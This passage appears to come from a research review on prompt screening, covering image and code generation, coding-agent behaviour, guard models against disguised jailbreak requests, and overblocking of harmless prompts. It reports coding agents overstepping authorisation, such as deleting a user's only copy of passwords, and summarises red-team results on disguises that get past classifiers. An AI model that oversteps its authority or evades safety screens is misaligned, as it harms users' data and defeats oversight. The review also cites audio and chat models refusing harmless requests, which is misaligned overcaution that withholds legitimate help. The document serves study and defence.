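The prompt layer was still useful because the two layers made largely separate mistakes. In thinking mode, the prompt layer caught 46% of the forbidden images that the image layer missed and 48% of those it caught. In standard mode, where the mistakes overlapped somewhat more, the figures were 69% and 78%. The image layer can miss an image for reasons unrelated to how clearly the user asked for it.

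OpenAI doesn't say how many acceptable images each layer would have blocked, so the prompt layer's precision is unknown. A screen that flagged every prompt in the test would have low precision, because 78% of the images in standard mode and 93% in thinking mode were acceptable, even though OpenAI had designed all the prompts to produce forbidden images.

*Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an earlier test of the image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI built the automated test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the generator's safeguards. With prompt blocking and output blocking together, the system produced a forbidden image in 4.5% of cases and refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse before an image was drawn, forbidden images fell by about a third, to 2.9%, but refusals of acceptable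 requests more than doubled, to 14.4%. These conversations were unusually difficult, so both kinds of error should be rarer in ordinary use.

How well a prompt predicts a harmful image also depends on the subject. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts it wrote to produce forbidden images. The larger model made a safe image for 90.4% of the political prompts, 83.1% of the violent ones and 76.6% of those about self-harm, but for only 10.4% of the sexual ones. The safety system blocked nearly all the other sexual requests. If every blocked request would have led to a forbidden image, as OpenAI's label "Unsafe Generation Blocked" implies, a screen for sexual prompts would be right about 90% of the time and a screen for political prompts about 10%. Sexual content was also the most predictable category in Microsoft's text data, though the precision there was only 25%.

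Images can also contain harmful text. OpenAI asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for infographics that might help a beginner make dangerous biological substances, and an expert judged a few of them accurate enough to potentially do so. Filters for nudity or gore would not have flagged these infographics. OpenAI now applies a separate biological policy to both the inputs and outputs of its image models.

### Editing an uploaded photograph

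When a user uploads a photograph to edit, the words of the request may describe only a small part of the resulting image. "Put this man in handcuffs" is a joke if the man is the user's brother at a costume party, but it produces a fake image of an arrest if he is a candidate in next week's election. A screen that reads only the text has to make the same prediction for both requests.

Checking the photograph separately doesn't solve this, because an ordinary portrait of a politician is as harmless as the instruction, and the harm comes from combining them. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes analyzing the uploaded image and the prompt together to detect malicious edits. This is still prompt screening, but it uses far more information than the user's sentence.

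OpenAI warns that the realism of its newer models could make fake sexual or political images of real people more convincing. In early 2026, news outlets reported on edits that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had made to pictures of real people.

Even if a screener interpreted the photograph and the instruction together perfectly, it couldn't decide some cases. A swimsuit picture may be welcome if the person shown asked for it, but abusive if a classmate did. Checking the output doesn't solve this, because neither the inputs nor the finished image shows whether the person consented. An operator can ask for evidence of consent, or forbid certain edits of all real people, which would also block people who want to edit pictures of themselves.

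There is little public data on how often such edits get through. OpenAI's results for version 2.5 group compromising depictions of real people and requests based on images with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. The larger model made a safe image for 74.5% of the prompts in this category, the safety system blocked 23.9%, and 1.64% ended in a forbidden image that would have reached the user. Because the category is mixed, these figures don't show how much checking the photograph and prompt together contributed.

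## How well does a coding request predict harmful code?

A coding request predicts harm well when the user asks for malicious code. It is a much weaker predictor of security flaws that nobody asked for, and a poor predictor of whether an AI agent, which runs commands as well as writing code, will damage something during an ordinary job. In one sample of real coding tasks, about one in nine introduced a possible security flaw, although the requests were harmless.

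### Malicious code that the user asked for

People who want an AI model to write malware usually have to describe what it should do, so their prompts give a screen plenty of evidence. *Code as a Weapon* (Young, 2026) presents 6,675 prompts for testing whether coding models refuse harmful requests. A panel of judges classified 4,748 of them as requests for malicious code that would run and 1,923 as requests for harmful security knowledge, which a person would still have to turn into an attack. The classification stayed stable when Young enlarged the collection and replaced the judges. But nearly every prompt in the collection is harmful, so researchers can't use it to measure how well a screen would distinguish a criminal from a security tester who has permission to attack a system.

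Models refuse some requests for malware. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of such prompts, cites a 2024 test in which 11 models refused 28.7% of 473 requests. They refused 40.4% of the requests for new code, but 11.5% of those that supplied existing code. For those models, a screen that recognised every request would have had a precision of at most 71%, and lower if some of the code didn't work. If newer models refuse more of these requests, precision will be lower for them, as it is for text.

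### Security flaws in ordinary code

An ordinary request can also produce code that an attacker could exploit. For instance, a web shop's search box may pass whatever a visitor types straight to the database, letting the visitor enter commands and read other customers' records. Programmers classify such mistakes with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software security weaknesses.

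AI models have written insecure code for years. In a 2021 study, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, complete programs in 89 scenarios chosen for their security risks. About 40% of the results were vulnerable, according to *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026).

Much newer models still write insecure code in response to harmless requests. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, gave 250 harmless Python tasks to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked for secure production code and told the models which weaknesses to avoid. On average, 23% of the outputs still contained a weakness that Semgrep, a program that scans code for insecure patterns, could detect. In 12.7% of cases, the code contained a weakness but passed tests of whether it worked, so more than half of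 the flawed programs would have given the user no obvious reason to look for a problem.

The tasks came from a search for failures, so the 23% is not a base rate for ordinary programming. For each of 25 common weaknesses, a language model wrote realistic tasks based on examples in the CWE catalogue. The next step removed every mention of attacks or weaknesses and added language a careful developer might use, such as a reminder to sanitise input. The researchers then ran the tasks and kept those that led to code that Semgrep flagged.

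There would have been no good reason for a prompt screen to block these tasks. In the paper's example, a user asks for a secure web application that looks up user information and password hashes. The resulting code may still let an attacker send commands to the database.

Einstein and colleagues also studied 203 tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, which are closer to ordinary use. In 22 of these tasks (11%), the changes introduced at least one new finding (a warning from the analyser). Another 146 tasks (72%) had no findings at all. In total, the changes introduced 53 findings and removed 21. Blocking all 203 requests would have prevented the new findings, but developers would have lost 181 changes that introduced none.

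Screening for requests that mention security weaknesses could make predictions worse. Einstein and colleagues found that their harmless-sounding tasks led to flawed code more often than tasks written directly from CWE descriptions. They suggest that safety training has made models more careful with suspicious requests but not with ordinary ones. Naming a weakness may also lead the model to avoid it. Selection may explain part of the difference, since the pipeline kept harmless-sounding tasks that had already led to flawed code.

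### What static analysis sees and misses

Semgrep is a static analyser, meaning it examines code without running it. It searches for patterns such as a call to a function known to be dangerous. CodeQL, a more advanced analyser, turns the code into a database and can trace a visitor's input through several functions to a place where it could do damage. Static analysers are best at finding local mistakes like these. They usually miss flaws that depend on what the program is for, such as a missing check on whether one customer may open another customer's invoice.

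*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured how well warnings from the analysers Semgrep and Bandit identified insecure code on three sets of Python tasks. The table shows the results for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models tested. The phi values are calculated from the published rates.

| Task set and how the researchers judged security | Insecure programs | Recall | Precision | Phi |
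|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus: security tests | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% | 0.05 |
| BaxBench: attacks on the running program | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% | −0.03 |
| RiskyPy: an AI judge | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% | 0.12 |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers missed nearly all insecure programs, and their recall was no higher than 5.6% for the other two models. Recall was high on RiskyPy because its creators kept only tasks for which an analyser had flagged a solution. But the analysers flagged 90% of all working programs there, so their warnings were of little use for telling insecure programs from secure ones. The RiskyPy labels are also uncertain, since two experts who checked 50 programs agreed on only 33.

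Some warnings conflict with the task. The BaxBench instructions require a server to accept connections from other machines, which Semgrep flags as a risk. Lunghi and colleagues passed this warning to the models, which removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. The tests could no longer reach the server.

The 23% in *SecureForge* could be too high, because Semgrep raises false alarms, or too low, because it misses many flaws. Einstein and colleagues also used Semgrep's warnings to improve the models' system instructions, which reduced the rate of flagged code by up to 48%. This improvement is hard to judge because Semgrep measured it too. In the RiskyPy tests by Lunghi and colleagues, methods guided by an analyser significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge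 confirmed a significant gain in secure, working programs in only two.

An analyser can get the overall rate right while misclassifying many individual programs. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, checked 1,080 AI-written code samples by hand and found that 61% were secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%, but only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human verdict. If those percentages cover all the samples, CodeQL was no more accurate than labelling every sample secure.

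Analysers may disagree about whether code has improved. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL found 37 types of weakness in C and C++ code from ten models, and 29 when the models acted as security-conscious assistants. The count from another analyser, Snyk Code, rose from 10 to 12.

### Vague requests

The quality of a request predicts some kinds of flaw in the code. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used 165 Python tasks, each written in four versions. The clearest version read like an expert engineer's specification, while the vaguest read like a beginner's request, with missing details and sometimes contradictions. None of the versions mentioned security. Ten models wrote the code, and the researchers counted flaws only in programs that did what the user had asked.

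The next table compares the clearest and vaguest versions. The last column gives the phi for a screen that blocked the vaguest requests and passed the clearest, assuming each version produced the same number of working programs.

| Type of weakness | Flawed code, clearest requests | Flawed code, vaguest requests | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 49.8% | 0.39 |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1% | 58.6% | 0.36 |
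| Control flow | 14.8% | 36.4% | 0.25 |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9% | 38.0% | 0.06 |
| Injection of commands or other harmful input | 31.3% | 30.8% | −0.01 |

Wang and colleagues think that vague requests lead models to write the simplest code. If a request doesn't specify who should have access to a file, the model may let everyone open it. Encryption depends more on recalling the right library, so a clearer request helps less. For injection, the simplest code is insecure even when the request is clear.

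For access-control code, a screen that blocked the vaguest requests would have a higher phi than most of the correlations measured for text. Half of its blocks would still be needless, and they would mostly affect beginners. An operator could instead have the model respond to vague requests by asking a question before writing the code, such as who should be allowed to see the data.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, found even higher rates with requests designed to be risky. All eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time on average. The rate was 66% for ambiguous requests, such as one for a login system that didn't mention protecting passwords, and 52% for requests that conflicted with good security practice, such as switching off a certificate check. A screen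 could recognise the conflicting requests more easily, but they led to vulnerable code less often than the ambiguous ones.

Adding security guidance to the prompts reduced the vulnerability rate by 37% to 45%, depending on the model. The guidance helped least when the user wanted something insecure. In those cases, up to 19% of outputs went from secure to vulnerable after the researchers added it.

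### One changed character

Wang and colleagues also reworded their prompts without changing the meaning, and the average rates barely changed. Individual outputs are much less stable. Sternfeld and colleagues made tiny changes to prompts for three open coding models in five programming languages, replacing one character, three characters or a whole token. They then ran separate tests of whether the code worked and whether it was secure.

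At temperature zero, three runs of each unchanged prompt gave different results in only 2 of 324 cases, so chance explains few of the differences in results between the original and altered prompts.

One task asked for a Python function to unpack an archive, a single file that bundles many others, into a chosen folder. The name of each bundled file can include a path. An attacker can create an archive with a path that leads out of the chosen folder, so that unpacking it writes a file elsewhere on the computer.

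The original code from DeepSeek-Coder prevented this. It checked that every file in the archive would be unpacked inside the chosen folder. If any file failed the check, the function stopped before unpacking anything.

Sternfeld and colleagues then replaced the comma after "otherwise" with a capital V. The new code checked that the archive and the folder existed, but no longer checked where the files would go. Both versions would correctly unpack an ordinary archive into an existing folder, so the user might never notice the difference.

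No general rule about wording could have predicted this result. At most positions in the prompts, only a few of the 18 changes the researchers tried affected the outcome. Changes in the middle of a prompt tended to do the most damage. Overall the changes did more harm than good, but some made the code safer. In one task, altering a mention of the user ID led Qwen3-Coder to add an input check it had previously left out.

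The three models are small or old compared with today's best models, and the paper doesn't show how often a typo would matter in a leading commercial model. A further test on OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, gave broadly similar results.

### Reading the model's internal state

Before a model writes any code, its internal state contains some information about whether that code will be secure. Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that use the numbers inside a model, to predict from its state at the last token of the prompt whether the code would be both functional and secure.

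AUC, also called AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random good output above a random bad one. Guessing would score 0.5. The probes' average AUC was 0.753 for weaknesses in how code handles input, such as a missing path check, and 0.674 for insecure defaults, such as a weak encryption setting.

The researchers suggest that a model has to decide on a function's overall structure early, including whether to add a check. It may choose a setting only when it reaches that point in the code, so a probe on the prompt's final token would miss that choice. A probe applied during generation might therefore predict insecure defaults better, much as a classifier can judge a partly written text.

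These scores don't show that a screen could predict security flaws in new requests. Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and weakness, then tested it on other variations of the same prompts. They also left out combinations in which fewer than 10% of the changes affected the outcome. The predicted outcome included whether the code would work at all, and predicting that alone gave similar scores (0.731 and 0.675). An operator who rents a closed model also usually can't read its internal state.

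### Can a model judge its own code?

Asking the model whether its code is secure is easier, but its answer may not be reliable. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, 2026) had three models write code and then, in a separate request, estimate the probability that it was secure. If the estimates were well calibrated, about 80% of the programs rated 80% likely to be secure would be secure.

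GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemini 2.0 Flash were all overconfident about the security of their code. On 100 small security-sensitive tasks, GPT-4o-mini produced secure, working code in only 12% to 15% of attempts. The models' overconfidence was worse on 125 tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities in real software projects. In 83% of those attempts, GPT-4o-mini produced code that failed the security standard and rated it at least 80% likely to be secure. The figure was 74% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 70% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

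Siddiq and colleagues counted code as insecure if it failed its ordinary tests, so these figures include code that was broken but not insecure. Failed builds, where the project wouldn't compile, accounted for 45% to 82% of the increase in calibration error from the small tasks to the real projects. Stronger models may also judge their own code better than the three tested.

Models can anticipate some security weaknesses in code before they write it. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked models to list the security risks of a task, then gave them their own warnings while they coded. On average, this reduced the weaknesses that the tasks targeted by 1.9%, and for GPT-4o by 12.4%. Warnings that named the right weakness and explained how to avoid it helped more, but smaller models often failed to write such warnings, and some did slightly worse when given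 their own.

### Agents that do more than the user asked

An agent can do damage even if every line of code it writes is secure. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to prepare a directory "for a clean run". The request is harmless, but a careless agent may delete files the user needs. A prompt screen could recognise an explicit request to delete everything in the directory, but this user hasn't made one.

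In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go beyond what the user has authorised. They built 500 scenarios, each with a harmless request that an agent could complete without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some passwords. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest, but three of the four agent products they tested also deleted the passwords.

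The table shows how often three models overstepped in each product, with the same set of scenarios.

| Agent product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate varied by a factor of 25 depending on the product. Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands to the way it asks before continuing. They tested the agents without a separate permission check on each action, so users who leave such checks on should face less risk. The true rates may also be somewhat lower, because about a quarter of the cases that the automatic scoring flagged in a sample of 50 were false alarms.

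The request can still help predict harm. In a separate pilot set of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues compared requests that stated what the agent was allowed to touch with otherwise identical requests that didn't. For GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, removing this statement raised the rate of harmful runs from 0% to 17.1%. A screen that blocked every request without the statement would have caught all the harmful runs, but about five out of six requests it blocked would have been harmless. In the main set of 500 scenarios, where other features also varied, removing the statement raised the rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

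Coding agents make unrequested changes, many of which may be harmless. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents altered code they should have left alone in up to 59.3% of cases and created unrequested files in up to 10.3%. The same models behaved very differently in different agent products, so screening only the request would omit the product, which is one of the best predictors of what the agent will do.

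## How often do disguised harmful requests pass a prompt screen?

Recent guard models miss roughly one in ten disguised requests of kinds already published, but one of the best missed about two-thirds of newly written ones. A request that passes the screen doesn't always produce a harmful answer, because the model may still refuse or misunderstand it. Anthropic found that adding a prompt screen reduced the share of attempts that ended in a harmful answer from about 14% to 2%.

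### How attackers change the statistics

A screen's recall on a test set predicts its recall in use only if users write prompts similar to those in the test set. Attackers instead reword a request until the screen passes it, so the harmful prompts that reach the model are the ones the screen misclassified.

If a screen stops 95% of disguised requests, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts has a 51% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.95¹⁴), and 45 attempts raise the chance to 90%. Real attempts aren't independent. A screen that blocks one wording will often block similar ones, which helps the operator, but the attacker also learns from each failure. An operator can make it harder to keep trying by suspending accounts that trigger many blocks.

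A single disguise can also work for many requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier paper from Anthropic, call a disguise universal if it reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject. Once someone finds and shares such a disguise, the screen's recall on that subject can fall from 95% to nearly zero without any change to the screen.

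However, disguising a request can make the answer worse, because the model has to understand the disguised request and still answer it well. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They warn that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

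### Guard models on published and new disguises

In 2024, most guard models did much worse on disguised prompts than on ordinary ones. Rao and colleagues compared the models by F1, a score that is high only when both precision and recall are high. The disguised set also contained harmless prompts written in the same style.

| Guard | F1, ordinary prompts | F1, disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.5 | 32.6 |
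| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4, instructed to act as a guard | 93.4 | 81.6 |
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 |

WildGuard had an advantage because Rao and colleagues had trained it on disguised prompts produced by the same process as those in the test. When they left out that part of the training data, its score on disguised prompts fell to 77.1.

In another test, the guards checked both the prompts sent to Tulu 2, an open model, and its responses. Without a guard, Tulu 2 complied with 79.8% of disguised harmful requests. With Llama Guard 2, 53.1% of the disguised requests still succeeded. With WildGuard, 2.4% succeeded, and the system refused 0.4% of harmless prompts.

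Training an existing guard can also help it catch disguised requests, but can make it flag more harmless prompts. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on Rao and colleagues' test set, where it flagged 78.7% of the ordinary harmful prompts and 51.3% of the disguised ones. They then trained it on 1,000 examples to write a short analysis of each prompt before giving its verdict. After training, it flagged 92.1% of the disguised prompts. But the share of harmless prompts in the same style that it flagged rose from about 7% to 28% (calculated from the published precision and recall), so it had partly learned to flag the style itself.

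Results for the same guard also vary widely between test sets. The original Llama Guard 3 flagged 90% of the disguised prompts in the public JailbreakBench set and 51% of those in Rao and colleagues' set. In a third test, it flagged 22% of 935 harmful prompts, most of them disguised. The researchers ran it with different settings, which may explain some of the variation.

The newest guards recognise most published disguises. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested several guards on 3,095 prompts from three public collections of disguised harmful requests and harmless prompts that resemble them. Two guards reached an F1 of 94, and another reached 88.

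New disguises are much harder to recognise. The third test of Llama Guard 3 comes from Young (2025), *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which compared ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The most accurate guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless and nearly all the new ones were harmful, but the gap is about as large when only harmful prompts are counted. The published totals imply that Qwen3Guard flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

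Young suspects some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, though the data can't prove it. The new prompts were also less openly harmful. At least one of the printed examples is a general security question that an honest employee might ask, so a guard that passed it wasn't necessarily wrong. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 145 new prompts, all from the same study.

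Guard models can also miss threats after they are deployed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes one that the security company Sangfor trained on about 200,000 examples and deployed on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, monitoring found threats that the guard had missed. The researchers chose six for further work. Three were new kinds of disguise, and three were harmful subjects that the guard hadn't covered.

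### Filters before and after the model

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) disguised 417 harmful requests using ten published techniques and sent them to seven models, though they did not test every technique on every model. GPT-4 judged which attempts had succeeded. Six filters then checked the prompts, and five of them also checked the outputs. Nearly every technique triggered at least one filter.

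The table averages results for four techniques that each succeeded at least 94% of the time against Mistral 7B, an open model. Nearly all the outputs were harmful, so it is fair to compare how often each filter flagged prompts and outputs. The figures for plain harmful prompts and harmless prompts come from a separate test.

| Filter | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Disguised prompts flagged | Outputs flagged | Attempts that passed both checks | Harmless prompts flagged |
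|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 77% | 73% | 63% | 21% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 85% | 81% | 8% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 47% | 40% | 41% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | over 99% | 28% | under 1% | 100% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a filter | 99% | 74% | 95% | 2% | 14% |

Neither checking prompts nor checking outputs was consistently better. Llama Guard and OpenAI's classifier flagged slightly more prompts than outputs, while o3 flagged many more outputs. Most of o3's difference came from one technique, where it flagged only 23% of the prompts but 86% of the outputs. Checking both helped every filter that made useful distinctions. Llama Guard missed 15% of the disguised prompts, and checking the outputs as well cut the misses to 8%.

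The results for all models and techniques are misleading because they include failed attempts, which produce harmless outputs that an output check should pass. This often makes prompt screens look far better than output checks. One technique succeeded against GPT-4o 5% of the time, and Llama Guard flagged 88% of its prompts but 4% of the outputs. Another succeeded 71% of the time, and Llama Guard flagged 39% of its prompts and 85% of the outputs.

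Nearly every technique was caught by at least one filter, but an operator has to choose a filter before knowing which technique an attacker will use. Prompt Guard's catches were worthless in this test because it also flagged every harmless prompt. The results for o3 are more convincing. No more than 9% of attempts passed both of its checks for any combination of technique and model, although each request cost about one cent to check and o3 wrongly flagged 14% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

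The bigger limitation is that most of these techniques were built to defeat an unfiltered model. Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced ones got past filters more often but succeeded less often against the models. An attacker who knew that a service screened prompts with o3 would look for disguises that o3 misses.

### Attackers who knew about the filters

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a prompt screen and an output check, and an estimated 183 took an active part. Anthropic told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a universal disguise that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No attacker got answers to all ten questions with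 even half the detail that a model without safety training would give.

To measure what each part of the system contributed, the researchers tested a random 10% of the attackers' queries on different versions of the system. An AI grader compared each answer with a list of the information that a model without safety training typically provided. An attempt counted as successful if its answer scored at least half as much as that model's.

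| Version of the system | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and a prompt screen | 2% |
| Safety training, a prompt screen and an output check | 0.5% |

The prompt screen stopped about six out of every seven attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against the safety-trained model. This is strong evidence in favour of prompt screening, because the people who wrote the queries knew about the screen and could earn money by defeating it. Safety training did much less, and the output check stopped three-quarters of the few successful attacks that remained.

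The comparison doesn't include a version with only an output check, so it's hard to separate the effects of the screen and the check. The part added first gets the credit for any attempt that both would have stopped. If the output check alone stopped three-quarters of all otherwise successful attempts, the same share it stopped among those that passed the screen, then 3.5% of attempts would still succeed. The real figure could be higher or lower. The table therefore shows how much a prompt screen achieves by itself, but not how much protection an operator would lose by removing it from a system that also checks outputs.

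The rate for the model without safety training was low, although nothing in that version was meant to stop an attempt. Sharma and colleagues think attackers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the safeguards, so even a fully cooperative model's answer would lack the forbidden information.

This screen was unusually powerful and strict. Anthropic built it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it was protecting, and also trained it to block requests for answers in a form the output check couldn't interpret. The whole system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. An improved version reduced that to about 1.74%, and even fewer of the sampled attempts succeeded against it. But those attempts were aimed at the older system, so they were an easier test for the improved one.

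A prompt screen is somewhat less accurate on disguises that were left out of its training. In a separate automated test about chemical weapons, Anthropic's prompt classifiers did worse on unfamiliar disguises than on familiar ones, while its output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new disguise changes the prompt more than it changes the harmful answer. The unfamiliar disguises also tended to produce poorer answers, which may have looked more suspicious. Fewer than 5% of attempts in this test succeeded against both kinds of classifier, compared with 86% against safety training alone.

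Cunningham and colleagues describe later tests in which attackers sent 695,000 queries to a newer version of the two-part design and found 13 disguises that each got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of the disguises worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Anthropic responded by replacing the prompt screen with an exchange check.

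Thirteen successes in 695,000 queries is about one in 53,000. An operator worried about insults would be very happy with that rate, because each insult does limited harm, so the average matters. For weapons, one disguise that works on every question could be enough to help someone through a long and dangerous process, so the number of hours needed to find it is a better measure of safety than the share of attempts that fail.

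### Could a better screen stop every disguise?

A mathematical result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) suggests that no screen much weaker than the model can be guaranteed to catch every disguised harmful request. The result relies on the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that someone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing time, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several ways to build one, each relying on a mathematical problem they believe is hard.

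From this assumption, Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The filter fails because, unlike the model, it doesn't have enough computing time to recover the hidden request.

They also prove versions that hold for far more powerful filters, including ones slower than the model. These versions require the model to share a secret with the attacker or to have a public key that the attacker can use. Ball and colleagues show similarly that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient output check can distinguish from safe ones, even if the check uses more computing time than the model. The proofs therefore give no reason to prefer prompt checks to output checks, or the reverse.

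The result shows what is possible in principle, but it doesn't measure how many disguised requests pass a real screen. The proof constructs a special model and doesn't show that any commercial model behaves like it. Ball and colleagues accept that the constructed model's behavior may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes become real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfect screen, but it doesn't rule out a screen that stops 98% of attempts.

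The main result also does not cover a screen with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that such a screen would be pointless, because its owner could use it in place of the untrusted model. The screen in Anthropic's prototype still came fairly close. It was the same size as the model but needed less computation because it only had to output a verdict.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger screens cope better with new disguises in practice. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that larger ones lost less accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. Young found that the smaller version did better in two families of guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. The 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma classified 62.4% of prompts correctly, compared with 54.7% for the 9-billion-parameter version. The Anthropic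 study is more informative about size because the researchers kept the other training settings fixed, whereas the published guard models may differ in more than their number of parameters.

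## How often does a prompt screen block requests that would have ended safely?

Five guard models each flagged between 5% and 15% of a sample of real chat messages that researchers considered harmless. Some needless blocks happen because the screen misclassifies a harmless prompt, such as a question about killing a computer process. In other cases, the screen correctly flags a harmful prompt, but the model would have refused it or given safe help anyway.

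### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Researchers usually measure how often safe requests are misread by testing harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 hand-written prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One of the harmless prompts asks where to find a murder of crows, and another asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. The researchers tested chat models rather than separate screens, and concluded that the models were too sensitive to certain words.

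*OR-Bench* (2024) uses language models to turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound suspicious, and a panel of models removes any that seem unsafe. The paper gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, as a borderline case that a model should answer.

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, reports results on both sets. It also covers ordinary requests from Alpaca, a set of simple tasks written by a language model, and WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows the share of prompts each guard flagged.

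| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 10.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| PolyGuard | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

A low rate of flagging harmless prompts on XSTest is weak evidence of a low rate elsewhere. WildGuard did best on XSTest but nearly worst on OR-Bench. The two Qwen3Guard models might have flagged fewer prompts if the researchers had not counted their middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a newer guard that flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

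Flagging rates are far higher on the thousand hardest OR-Bench prompts. *Exstill* (2026) reports that two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 73% and 82% of them and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 91%, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 11%. The paper's own two guards flagged 7% and 15%. Their developers had an interest in the comparison, but still found that the larger of the two Qwen3Guard models was the best at recognising harm overall.

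Blocking a harmless prompt can still prevent a harmful response. When Hu and colleagues gave six models prompts drawn mostly from XSTest, 6% to 14% of the harmless prompts got a response that GPT-5 labelled harmful.

### Speech that depends on its background

Spoken requests can be harder to judge because background sounds may change their meaning. For example, a question about killing an enemy could be harmless if a video game is playing in the background. Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) built 500 such recordings from 50 background scenes for *AOR-Bench*, then varied the speaker's gender, emotion and speed to make 3,000. In a sample, human listeners judged 92% of the spoken requests harmful without the background sound and 95% of the full recordings harmless.

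In tests, 12 audio models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless recordings. These were the models' own refusals, so the results don't directly measure how often a separate screen would block such requests. But a screen that reads only a transcript would lack the evidence it needs to pass them.

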